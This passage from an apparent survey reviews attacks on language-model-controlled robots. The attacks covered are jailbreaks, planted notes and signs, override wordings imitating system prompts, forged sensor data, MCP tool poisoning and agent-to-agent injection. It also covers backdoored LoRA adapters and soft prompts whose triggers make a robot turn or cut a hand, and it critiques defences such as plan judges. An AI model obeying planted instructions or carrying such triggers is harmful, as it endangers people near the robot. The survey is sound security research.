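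*BadRobot* defines a successful attack using two checks. S_L is 1 if the model's words are safe and 0 if they are not, and S_A does the same for its action. An attack succeeds if S_L × S_A = 0, so it succeeds even when the model refuses in words but makes a dangerous movement (1 × 0 = 0). Zhang and colleagues define S_A as a function of the action alone, but the danger of a movement depends on where the robot is. A proper check would need the form S_A(a, x), where a is the action and x is the state of the robot and its surroundings.

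Missing information is only part of the explanation. For the second column of the RoboPAIR results, the researchers made a harmful request, waited for the refusal, and then asked for the same movements without the harmful details. The first request was still in the conversation, so the model had enough information to recognise the purpose, but the Go2 complied in 34 of 35 trials. Robey and colleagues conclude that these robots are "fundamentally unaligned", even for people who are not trying to deceive them, and that attackers may not need an elaborate search for jailbreaks.

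Later work exploits this gap. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes Blindfold, an attack in which harmless-sounding language hides an unsafe physical effect. The paper itself studies mission hijacking, where the robot breaks no safety rule but performs a task that nobody authorized.

### Notes on the table

Planted text is a different problem because the user's request may be harmless. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested it on a sorting task in which fruit belonged in a blue basket, vegetables in a green one and everything else in a red one. The attacker needed only to leave a note in view. The researchers printed 20 notes meant to change the outcome, plus a harmless greeting as a control, and photographed each in three layouts on a table below the baskets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B each received a photograph and one of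 three commands, and returned an item, a basket and a list of steps, but the robot arm beside the table never moved. The researchers ran every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini and 5.0% on Qwen. The control note never changed the destination. Wording mattered far more than layout:

- Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a basket or drop-off point never worked on any model.
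- Notes that claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, and in 6% to 13% on Qwen.
- Notes that contradicted the command worked in 20% to 47% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, and in 5% to 9% on Qwen.
- Notes that changed the sorting rule failed completely unless the user's command had stated a rule. When it had, they worked in 38% of trials on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen.

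The last result is a problem for operators because careful instructions gave the attacker a rule to rewrite. Gemini's overall rate was 41.2% with the most explicit command and 21.3% with the command that named only a fruit and the blue basket.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. The model had read the text correctly and given it too much authority. Qwen followed about 21% of the notes it mentioned, compared with roughly 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. It mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the 1,710 failed attacks on it, or about 345 trials, and complied in 90 others. Samarakoon and colleagues argue that Qwen complies whenever it mentions the note, which these counts do not support. They attribute Qwen's low compliance rate to inattention. That explains most of the failed attacks, but Qwen also seems to have been better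 than the other two models at rejecting the notes it noticed. The figures depend on a keyword search of the explanations, and models do not always explain their choices accurately.

Obeying a note is also not always a mistake. One of the most successful notes, a claim that the blue basket was out of service, worked in 89% of trials on GPT-4o and 82% on Gemini. A human worker might well respect such a notice. The robot cannot tell whether its writer was entitled to close the basket, and every act of obedience counts as a compromise in the experiment.

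Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. A standing instruction to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate call reduced it to 4.1% and 2.9%, respectively. Either defence reduced it to zero on Qwen. Painting over all text before the model received the image stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. None of the defences reduced performance on the sorting task, which requires no reading. But a robot that fetches medicine or finds a shelf by its number could not work with the text painted over, and it would also miss genuine warning signs.

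Other attacks design the sign with an optimization program. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) targets drones, vehicles and other robots whose models interpret camera images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of text attacks on household robots, reports that CHAI optimizes both what a sign says and how it looks, and that it succeeded more than 87% of the time in experiments with real robots. Images without words can also redirect a robot. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* describes a white-box attack that adjusts an object's appearance until a navigation model that sees it behaves as the attacker wants.

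### Text, speech and forged range readings in ROS 2

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) traces injected input through a ROS 2 robot, a TurtleBot3 Waffle simulated in Gazebo, to its velocity commands. The robot's software extracts text from camera images and passes it to a language model, which chooses a destination. Fixed code then publishes the matching command to `/cmd_vel`. The robot's task was to go to zone A, but the attacker wanted it to go to zone B.

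Dorzhiev tried three wordings a hundred times each on five models. The first was an open command to ignore earlier instructions. The second imitated a line from the system prompt, and the third used markers like those that separate instructions from other text in some models' input. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in the wrong zone.

| Model | Open override | Fake system line | Fake markers |
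|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99 | 93 | 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3n (about 4B) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model's size, given in billions of parameters by the number before "B", does not predict its resistance. Two small models resisted the open override, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama followed it every time. Dorzhiev suspects that training made the small models reject certain phrases, which would explain why they stopped resisting when the format changed.

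DeepSeek's 61%, the only intermediate result, had been 100% after five runs, so Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs for each attack. That is good advice for estimating a single cell of the table, but repeating one sentence 100 times, at a setting meant to make the model's answers repeatable, is weak evidence of how often a differently worded sentence would succeed. Samarakoon and colleagues repeated each combination only ten times but tested twenty notes, and found success rates from zero to 100%. DeepSeek's figure also includes 15 runs in which the server answered too late, which Dorzhiev counted as failed attacks. Without them, it would be 61 of 85, or 72%.

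To test speech, Dorzhiev generated one synthetic recording of each wording, transcribed it once with the speech recognizer Whisper, and submitted the transcript to DeepSeek 30 times. Two wordings succeeded every time, and the third succeeded 29 times and timed out once. Whisper's transcript of the third had a word error rate of 91.7%, but DeepSeek still identified the destination.

The final channel was the robot's LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. A program groups the sensor's 360 readings into eight directions, labels each direction clear or close, and puts the summary in the model's system prompt. Dorzhiev published forged readings ten times a second, and all 90 runs on DeepSeek went as the attacker wanted. The robot turned away from a phantom obstacle, stopped when phantom obstacles surrounded it, and stopped even when the way ahead was clear but the other seven directions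 looked blocked.

Dorzhiev calls this prompt injection in a broad sense, but the forged data contain no instruction, and turning away from an obstacle 30 centimetres ahead is normally correct. The 100% rate reflects a controller that never compares its sensors with one another. The attack also requires access to the robot's network, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that an intruder who has it could publish to `/cmd_vel` directly. Forged readings hide the attack better, because the logs would show a robot reacting sensibly to an obstacle, and a monitor that checks whether the model approved each command would find nothing wrong. Authentication in ROS 2 would keep such an intruder out.

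Dorzhiev also built a filter for the text and speech channels. It looks for suspicious phrases, blocks any message that names both zones, and sends doubtful cases to a second language model. It stopped all the original attacks. Two of 19 disguised versions got through, in 58 of 570 trials. One used a synonym missing from the filter's list, and the other spelled out the destination with hyphens between the letters. Neither looked suspicious enough to reach the second model. Much of the filter's success came from the rule against naming both zones, which would be hard to keep in a real warehouse because it would also block an order to carry a box from zone A to zone B. The filter let through all 20 harmless test commands, but each named only one zone.

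### Instructions that lead a navigator astray

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on navigation agents, which turn a description of a route into movement. The attacker can add text to the agent's input but cannot see inside the model. To find effective text, the attacker runs a similar agent in simulation and scores how much each candidate text worsens the route. The attacker also uses a second model, Llama 2, to identify the words that most change the predicted output. The attacker's program keeps those words, replaces the weak ones and tries again.

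The resulting text made NavGPT, an indoor agent, fail in 75% of cases, whether it ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An outdoor flying agent failed in every case. The best of the simpler attacks caused failures in 50% of cases indoors and about 85% outdoors. Reminding NavGPT of its original goal lowered its failure rate with GPT-3.5 only from 75% to 68.8%.

*PINA* does not give the number of test runs behind these percentages, but every indoor rate in its main comparison is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests a small sample. NavGPT also navigated poorly before any attack. On a measure that combines reaching the goal with taking a short path, it scored 14.3 out of 100 with GPT-3.5 before the attack and 3.56 afterwards. Its average navigation error grew only from 8.49 to 8.76. The outdoor agent is better evidence of harm because it followed its routes perfectly before the attack, although any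 deviation from them counted as complete failure.

### False alarms

An attacker can stop a robot by exploiting its caution. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) consider someone who hides a cheap speaker near a robot and plays a short warning. The model has no reason to refuse, because it should halt when someone shouts a warning.

The researchers simulated a household robot with 25 possible actions and tested Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly heard. The researchers inserted alarms of one to five words into the transcript. They usually repeated each test 20 times for a single alarm and ten times for a combination. With the five most effective phrases and no defence, the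 robot stopped in 71% of trials with Gemini, 70% with GPT-5-Nano, 45% with InternVL and 84% with Qwen. Without an alarm, it stopped for no reason in less than 0.5% of trials.

Two different warnings usually stopped the robot more often than the same warning repeated. On GPT-5-Nano, two different warnings stopped it in 96.7% of trials and a repeated one in 69.4%. On Qwen, the rates were 90.0% and 45.8%. Steinberg and Gal think that the models treat separate warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, which is sound reasoning unless both come from the same speaker. False claims worked less often when the model could check them against the camera image. Across all models and defences, a false report of a spill stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, while a false report of an overheating motor, whose temperature the model could not look up, stopped it in 10.9%.

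Safety training does not seem to cause the stops. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse, and the overall stop rate hardly changed, from 13.8% to 14.5%. A general tendency to follow instructions appears to be enough to explain the stops.

They then compared the undefended prompt with six defensive ones. The most effective told the model to act only after at least three signals in five seconds, which reduced the average stop rate from 67.6% to 9.1%. Telling the model to distrust all audio reduced it to 11.7%, but then every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Under that instruction, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it used its turn to acknowledge the alarm instead of continuing the task. The combined 98% overstates the attack's effect because Qwen often stalled without any alarm. The increase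 over its normal behaviour was 31.5 percentage points.

If the model receives only a transcript, no prompt can enable it to tell whether the words came from a worker in danger or a hidden speaker. One of the six defences told the model to obey only registered voices, but it still stopped in 57.8% of trials on average because it could not recognize voices from text. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before transcription and leaving safety-critical stops to something other than the language model.

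A related attack slows the robot down. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) looks for text in a scene that triggers excessive reasoning.

### From the laboratory to a working robot

The experiments stop at different points between the attacker's words and a physical movement.

| Experiment | How the attack entered | What counted as success | Hardware moved? |
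|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, Dolphins | Typed text with recorded video | Dangerous driving plan | No |
| Robey and colleagues, Jackal and Go2 | Typed text; speech | Robot carried out the harmful task | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, two arms | Speech | Arm carried out the harmful action | Yes |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of printed notes | Attacker's choice of item and basket | No |
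| Dorzhiev | Text, synthetic speech, forged range readings | Attacker's choice of movement | Simulated |
| *PINA* | Text added to the agent's input | Failed route | Simulated |
| Steinberg and Gal | Text in an audio transcript | Model chose to stop | No |

Attacks made through spoken or typed requests seem to work about as well on hardware as in software. The requests that Robey and colleagues found offline worked on the real Go2 in every trial. In *BadRobot*, the average attack success rate against GPT-4-turbo was 71% in software and 69% on the robot arms, although the physical test used a smaller set of requests. The model receives nearly the same words in both settings, and the controller performs any valid function the model returns.

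Attacks that use signs or sounds are harder to transfer from experiments to real settings. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that a physical attack has to work at the robot's actual distance and viewing angle, in the available light and with objects in the way. Samarakoon and colleagues placed every note flat in the same spot under an overhead camera. Dorzhiev's images were computer-generated, and none of the audio in *RIPA* or the false-alarm study travelled through a noisy room. The reported CHAI results suggest that signs can work in real conditions, at least when an attacker optimizes them.

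An attack that succeeds in simulation can also leave its physical consequences unknown. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) injects instructions into teams of simulated household robots. Its simulator doesn't model fire or injury, so the paper measures whether the agents attempt the attacker's actions. On a real robot, a speed limit or a working obstacle sensor might stop the movement. An error might also grow, because each wrong movement changes the next camera image.

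The evidence on newer models is mixed. GPT-4o's better results in *BadRobot* are for overtly harmful requests, where improved refusal training can help. The newest models in the 2026 experiments, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were all easy to redirect or stop, but these are the faster and cheaper versions in their families. Larger current models might do better, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama's results in *RIPA* are a reason not to assume so. The sorting notes and false alarms contained no request that a model should refuse on principle. Resisting them requires knowing who is allowed to close a basket or call a halt, and nothing in the robot's input in these experiments could prove that.

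## What if a tool, another agent or the model is compromised?

A robot sorting fruit can ignore any notes on the table, but it can't work at all without its tools' descriptions, the messages from other agents in its fleet and the weights of its own model. Most checks treat these parts as trusted, even when an attacker controls one of them.

### Hostile tool descriptions

The model reads every tool's description, so whoever writes one can give the model instructions. *The Model Context Problem*, by aicentral, gives the example of a tool that looks to the user like an ordinary calculator, but whose description tells the model to read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool as a parameter. Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs discovered this attack, which is usually called tool poisoning.

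MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025, measured how often tool poisoning works. It tested 20 agents with 1,312 malicious cases based on 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers. According to the newsletter aicentral, the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, with the highest rate, 72.8%, on o1-mini. The newsletter also reports that more capable models were more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 are small models, so they don't illustrate this well. All 20 agents ran on models that are now more than a year old.

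The hostile server may be unrelated to the robot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate How MCP Prompt Injection Can Be Used* (2025) describes tool shadowing, in which one server's text changes how the model uses another server's tools. If a host connects to both a robot bridge and a weather service, a false statement about speed units in the weather tool's description could change the number in the next velocity command. That command would still reach the bridge from its usual client in the usual format.

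The security company Tenable used the same effect for a good purpose. Its researchers wrote a tool description that got the model to run a logging tool before any other tool. The logging tool recorded the name of the requested tool and the user's prompt. They also described a firewall tool that blocks unauthorized tools. Tenable's Ben Smith cautions that the results vary because models are not deterministic. Since both tools depend on the model following their descriptions, a tool description is a poor place for a robot's safety rules.

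A server can also become malicious after installation. In a "rug pull", a tool behaves well until an update changes it. The security company SentinelOne, quoted by The Hacker News, points out that a host can reuse the permission a user once gave a tool without asking again. An operator who approved a harmless battery monitor in March may therefore be running a harmful version in June. A host could compare each tool's current description with the one the operator approved. This would reveal changes to the description, but not changes to the code alone.

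### The dispute over MCP's launch command

When an MCP server runs on the same computer as the host, the host starts the server by running a command from the host's settings. The two then exchange messages through STDIO, the server's standard input and output. On 15 April 2026, the company OX Security reported that this launch step could let attackers take over computers.

Its researchers had been testing GPT Researcher, a program that lets users add their own MCP server by typing in the launch command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the computer ran any operating-system command they entered. A command that didn't start an MCP server produced an error message, but only after it had run. The researchers first suspected an adapter from the software company LangChain, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. They say they ran commands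 on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* gives OX's estimate of the scale: more than 200 open-source projects, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The 150 million downloads in the headline include repeat downloads by the same developers. The specific flaws OX found are firmer evidence. Its more than 30 private disclosures to software projects led to at least ten entries in the public vulnerability catalogue rated high or critical.

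Anthropic told OX that this was "expected behavior" and not a valid vulnerability, because the user must approve the change to the settings file. By OX's account, Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for checking the commands they pass to the interface. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, cannot each be expected to find and fix the same weakness.

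Each side is right about a different kind of installation. On a personal computer, someone who can edit the settings can usually run any program anyway, so the launch command gives them no new power. The host also has to start a program to find out whether it is an MCP server, so the command runs even if the launch fails. On a shared web service, the person who types the command may be a stranger, and asking that person for permission provides no protection.

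Other work gives some support to OX's broader complaint that MCP leaves too much to developers. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) finds that the specification makes many rules optional to suit different agents, and that the resulting software kits are easy to misuse. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 version moved still more enforcement from the protocol to developers. The US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP in May, and Jamison (2026) reports in *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* its warning that patches at isolated endpoints cannot fix the implicit trust between components.

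When a host also runs a robot bridge, Anthropic's position makes the integrator responsible for who can change a launch command. The integrator would have to treat the settings file as executable code and never fill it in from a web form or a model's output. OX's position implies a more pessimistic plan, which assumes that some component has already exposed the launch step and that a stranger's command will one day run on that computer.

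Such a command would not need the language model. If rosbridge runs on the same computer with its default settings, a hostile program could connect to port 9090 and publish velocities directly. It could also copy any ROS 2 security keys stored there. The model's refusals, the user's approval dialogs and any speed cap inside the MCP server would not prevent this. OX did not test a robot, but this route requires only ordinary access to a local network port. Running the robot bridge on a separate computer that accepts connections only from known programs would limit the damage, whichever side is right.

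### When a colleague passes on the instruction

An agent may refuse an instruction from a stranger but accept the same instruction from another agent in its organisation. In October 2026, several outlets reported on attacks of this kind by independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who calls them "protocol pivoting". According to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, six organisations acknowledged related vulnerabilities over five months: Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government.

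The attack starts with a minor agent, such as one that translates documents, because such agents often have weak filters or none. The agent reads a malicious instruction in its material and passes it on as an ordinary task. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* explains that the next agent carries it out because it trusts an internal sender, though it might have rejected the same text from the attacker. If the first agent received its task through MCP and handed it on through A2A, information about who authorized what is often lost in the handover, which neither protocol's checks cover. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) adds that the attack is hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

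Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that this is a form of prompt injection, and he has a good case. The malicious text still works only because a model treats it as an instruction, and the two flaws with published severity scores can be explained without a new theory. The Rapid7 flaw scored only 2.7 out of 10. The other, which scored 8, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The toolbox followed web redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker could use a crafted parameter to make it send requests to internal addresses that the attacker couldn't reach. Google fixed this with lists of permitted and blocked addresses, a standard remedy for a type of flaw that is much older than language models.

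The new name is still useful because it shows where a check is missing. A filter on the first agent's input does not screen tasks sent between agents, and a signature on such a task proves only which agent sent it. In the warehouse example, the planning agent might read a delivery note with a hidden instruction to leave the crate in front of a fire exit. If it passes this on through A2A, the fleet agent receives a properly authenticated task from its usual sender. To refuse the task, the fleet agent would need to know that the destination came from a delivery note and that a delivery note cannot authorize blocking a fire exit. None of the reported attacks involved a robot.

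A hostile agent can also attract work meant for other agents. Researchers at Trustwave SpiderLabs found that a rogue A2A agent could win every request by exaggerating its abilities, as The Hacker News reported in April 2025. In a warehouse, such an agent could accept the crate, send it to the wrong place and report the task as completed.

### Robots that mislead other robots

Liu and colleagues found few attacks on communication between robots in their survey, but they name four studies. *When Prompts Control Robots*, the study of simulated household teams, also examines how an injected instruction spreads from agent to agent. *InfectBot* studies how one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions to others. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* examines attacks on the messages that language-model-controlled robots use to coordinate. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot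 Navigation Systems* uses software to search for messages that mislead a team.

A message between robots can cause harm without containing an instruction. If one robot falsely reports that a corridor is clear, another may drive through it at full speed. A filter for suspicious commands would not catch the report, and the second robot's plan would follow correctly from it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a receiver needs to establish which robot made a claim, whether that robot has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it.

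They suggest that fleets should be designed on the assumption that some members may send false reports, and that several robots should have to confirm an important claim. With three robots and a rule that two must agree, one compromised member could not declare a corridor clear by itself. The rule works only if each robot makes its own observations, because two robots that repeat a report from the same ceiling camera add no evidence to it.

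Another defence in the survey gives each agent a separate model context, so that a malicious prompt to one does not directly enter the input of the rest. This protection is limited because the robots still have to exchange tasks and observations to work as a team. Liu and colleagues also call for tests that measure how many robots an attack reaches and how many handovers it survives, which are hard to infer from a success rate for a single robot.

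### A backdoor that has to fit the command format

Few robot developers train a language model from scratch. Many fine-tune an existing model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. LoRA is a common method for this, and developers share the resulting adapters through public repositories. A downloaded adapter can contain a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input.

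In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested whether such a backdoor could move a robot. They assumed an attacker who distributes a poisoned adapter but has no access to the robot, its network or its users' requests. The target was a ROS 2 system in which a model converts a spoken or typed order into a JSON command with a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration. A second program publishes that command to the wheels. They tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters, in the Turtlesim simulator and on a small Yahboom robot car.

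They built two poisoned training sets, each with about 500 normal examples and 300 malicious ones. The trigger was the phrase "robot car", which was supposed to make the robot turn left regardless of the order. In the first set, the malicious examples taught the model to write "Turn left" as an intermediate sentence. In the second, they taught it to produce a JSON command to turn at 1.57 radians per second for one second, which is a quarter turn.

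Only the second set worked reliably. After the first, the model did write the wrong sentence, but when the robot's software then prompted it for the final JSON command, it followed the user's original order and produced the correct movement. The controller did not act on the intermediate sentence, just as it did not act on the spoken refusals in *BadRobot*, but this time the mismatch between the model's words and actions protected the robot.

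That protection depends on the system's design. In the tested system, the model could still use the original order when it wrote the JSON. If another system passed only the intermediate sentence to a separate converter, "Turn left" would probably become a left turn. Integrators therefore can't assume that backdoors in a model's reasoning are harmless.

With the matching format, the backdoor made the robot turn left in about 83% of triggered trials, averaged across the models. Without the trigger, the models still chose the correct action more than 93% of the time, and the system still responded in under a second. An ordinary acceptance test would probably miss the backdoor unless a tester happened to say "robot car". A user could also say this natural phrase and trigger the backdoor by accident. The left turn was mild, but the same method could in principle attach the trigger to any command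 the format allows.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis then added a second model, Llama-3-8B, between the first model and the controller to compare the user's order with the JSON command and block the command if the two disagreed. This reduced the attack success rate to about 20%, stopping roughly three-quarters of the attacks that would have worked. The check rarely interfered with legitimate commands, but it increased the total delay from less than one second to between eight and nine seconds. They left DeepSeek out of the delay figures because its response times varied too much after fine-tuning.

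A nine-second delay that is only a nuisance when a robot is about to fetch a cup could cause a collision if it held up a stop command. A base that holds its last velocity of 0.2 metres per second would travel another 1.6 to 1.8 metres while the second model checked the command, and at one metre per second it would travel eight or nine metres. Stop commands would therefore have to skip the check, so it would not catch a backdoor planted to halt the robot.

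### MuTRAP and the cutting plan

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in an even smaller part of the system, the soft prompt. This is a short series of trained numbers that adapts a language model to a job such as kitchen work. The robots send requests to a shared model on a central server, and each robot adds its own soft prompt. The attacker cannot change the model, but either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training data.

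The training has two goals. Let F be the fixed model, p the soft prompt, x the user's request and y the correct plan. Let t be a trigger word and y* the attacker's plan. Training looks for the p that minimises

L(F(p, x), y) + L(F(p, x, t), y*)

averaged over the training examples, where L measures how far the model's output is from the desired plan. The first term keeps the robot useful when there is no trigger. The second produces the attacker's plan when there is one.

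The researchers tested seven models, from GPT2-Large to Qwen2.5-7B, each with two trigger words. The triggers produced the malicious steps in 97.3% to 100% of cases, and accuracy without a trigger was at least 99.4%. These figures, which come from comparing written plans, show how completely a small add-on can control a much larger model that nobody has tampered with.

MuTRAP can also plant many triggers at once, so an attacker does not have to reuse one suspicious word. Trigger words chosen by earlier methods worked badly in large numbers because the models began to treat almost any odd word as a trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues instead used an optimization program to find words that the model could distinguish from others. The table compares the two approaches, in percentages.

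| Triggers | Choice of words | Success of the weakest trigger | Accuracy without a trigger | Attack set off by an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Earlier methods | 86.7 | 97.1 | 71.6 |
| 10 | Optimized | 97.5 | 99.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | Earlier methods | 84.7 | 98.5 | 40.3 |
| 20 | Optimized | 98.1 | 99.6 | 1.6 |

The last column matters most for detection, because a tester who added random words to requests would soon discover the clumsy version but would need far more attempts to find the optimized one. Al Nahian and colleagues also point out that many existing scanners look for one dominant trigger, and they expect several independent triggers to weaken that signal. The paper does not test any defence.

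Ordinary performance would give the owner little warning of a backdoor. In tests on six household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome, with no trigger in the requests, average success was slightly higher after the attack on all five models. On Llama-2-7B, for example, it rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Success on individual tasks changed much more, in both directions, and such erratic performance makes it hard to tell a backdoor from ordinary failures. On one DeepSeek model, success at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, while on Llama-2-7B success at turning on the television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%.

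The physical demonstration used a UR5e robot arm on a Segway base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. The request was "serve apple" followed by the trigger word "herical". The robot's plan began normally, by placing the apple on the cutting board and picking up the knife, but ended by cutting the hand. Popular Science describes the same kind of demonstration with the trigger "CF". The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but it is a single staged scene and doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed physically.

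Someone still has to get the trigger into the request. In the paper, the attacker types it, which requires access to the robot's user interface. The trigger might also arrive on a sign or in a message from another agent, if the robot's software copies that text into the planner's input. A filter for malicious instructions would probably not catch the trigger, because it is a meaningless word.

### PROTEA's check on the plan

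*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence from members of the same Binghamton University team, uses a separate language model to judge a robot's plan, whoever or whatever produced it. The team designed it for plans whose steps look harmless individually but cause harm together, such as putting medicine in a cardboard box and, after several other steps, throwing away the box.

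PROTEA first removes objects unrelated to the plan from the description of the room. It then gives the judge one action at a time, along with the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far. If the judge finds the action safe, a second model call predicts how it will change the room, and PROTEA stores the result for the next step. If the judge finds it unsafe, the robot stops and makes a new plan. A six-step plan can take twelve model calls, whereas a judge that reads the whole plan at once needs one.

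To test it, the researchers took 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome and made malicious versions by inserting harmful behaviours. They wrote 91 of these behaviours, some obvious and others spread over as many as 13 actions. The table gives precision and recall for three of the six judges. Precision is the percentage of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the percentage of malicious plans that the judge flagged.

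| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 94.6 |

For these three, the elaborate method was worse than reading the whole plan, because it caught about as many malicious plans but raised many more false alarms. When the judges saw one action at a time, they became suspicious of harmless steps such as walking towards a rubbish bin. They also flagged wasteful actions as malicious, such as throwing away clean towels.

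PROTEA did help the other three judges, which had missed more when they read whole plans. With it, their recall was 78.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, 53.2% for Mixtral-8x22B and 50.7% for Phi-4. Removing irrelevant objects alone improved recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and the step-by-step method improved it further. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model. All the judges had most trouble with the loss of important items such as keys and phones.

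The number of false alarms depends on how many plans are harmless. If half the test plans were malicious, Grok-3-mini's figures imply that it flagged about 7% of harmless plans when it read them whole and 43% with PROTEA. At those rates, a household robot that made 20 harmless plans a day would stop for one or two of them if the model read each plan whole, and for eight or nine with PROTEA. Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both papers, told Popular Science that PROTEA is "reasonably accurate", which fits its recall better than its precision.

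The evaluation also did not test the original attack. The malicious plans came from the researchers' own dataset, not from a planner with a MuTRAP backdoor, and the six types of harm did not include cutting a person. A judge would probably catch a plan that ends in "cut hand" because it is so explicit, but an attacker who knew about the judge would choose something less obvious.

PROTEA's judge never receives the user's request, so the trigger word cannot reach it through that route. But the judge also cannot tell whether the plan matches what the user wanted. It would have no reason to stop the unwanted left turn in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's experiment, since turning left is harmless in an empty room. Their verifier could catch the turn because it compared the command with the user's request, but it would approve a dangerous action that the user had requested. Both defences also assume that the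 second model is trustworthy. If an integrator downloads it from the same source as the first, both models may contain the same backdoor.

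## What goes wrong when nobody attacks?

A robot can cause harm even when its user is honest, its model has no backdoor and every message on its network is genuine. Authentication and filters for malicious text don't prevent this kind of harm. Unlike attacks, these failures don't depend on anyone's intent, and they happen at a fairly steady rate. In a fleet that performs 1,000 tasks a day, an error that affects one task in a thousand will occur about once a day.

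### Harmless orders, dangerous plans

Suppose a user tells a robot, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The robot can obey by leaving the knife on a table within the child's reach or by putting it in a drawer. A model has no reason to refuse the order, so the only danger is in how it carries the order out. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks.

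In each task, the model receives a formal description of the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions. The description includes facts such as "a child is near the table", but not which actions are dangerous. The benchmark's software tracks dangerous actions with a hidden counter, d, which starts at zero. If the robot takes an action under the condition that makes it dangerous, the software adds that action's penalty to d. A plan is safe only if it reaches the goal with d still at zero. Fixed rules decide every case, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

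The main experiment tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview failed to produce a workable plan for 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced a dangerous plan for more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, and about 81% of its workable plans were safe. The share of workable plans that were safe was 57% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning turned on and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both found workable plans for more than 90% of the tasks.

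To separate planning ability from caution, Zhang and colleagues measure two rates. Feasibility, F, is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal. Safety intention, SI, is the share of plans that trigger no danger when the software supplies any missing precondition, so even a plan that would fail gets a safety verdict. The share of tasks completed safely, S, turns out to be close to their product:

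S ≈ F × SI

For Llama-3.1-405B, F is 52.5% and SI is 52.0%, so the formula predicts that the model will complete about 27% of tasks safely. Perfect planning would raise that only to about 52%.

Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised F by 26.8 percentage points and SI by only 4.5. Larger models therefore complete more tasks safely mainly because they complete more tasks overall. By the same formula, the share of plans that work and are dangerous is roughly F × (1 − SI). This share is 0.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and 25% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, even though their SI scores are similar, because the small model's dangerous plans almost never work.

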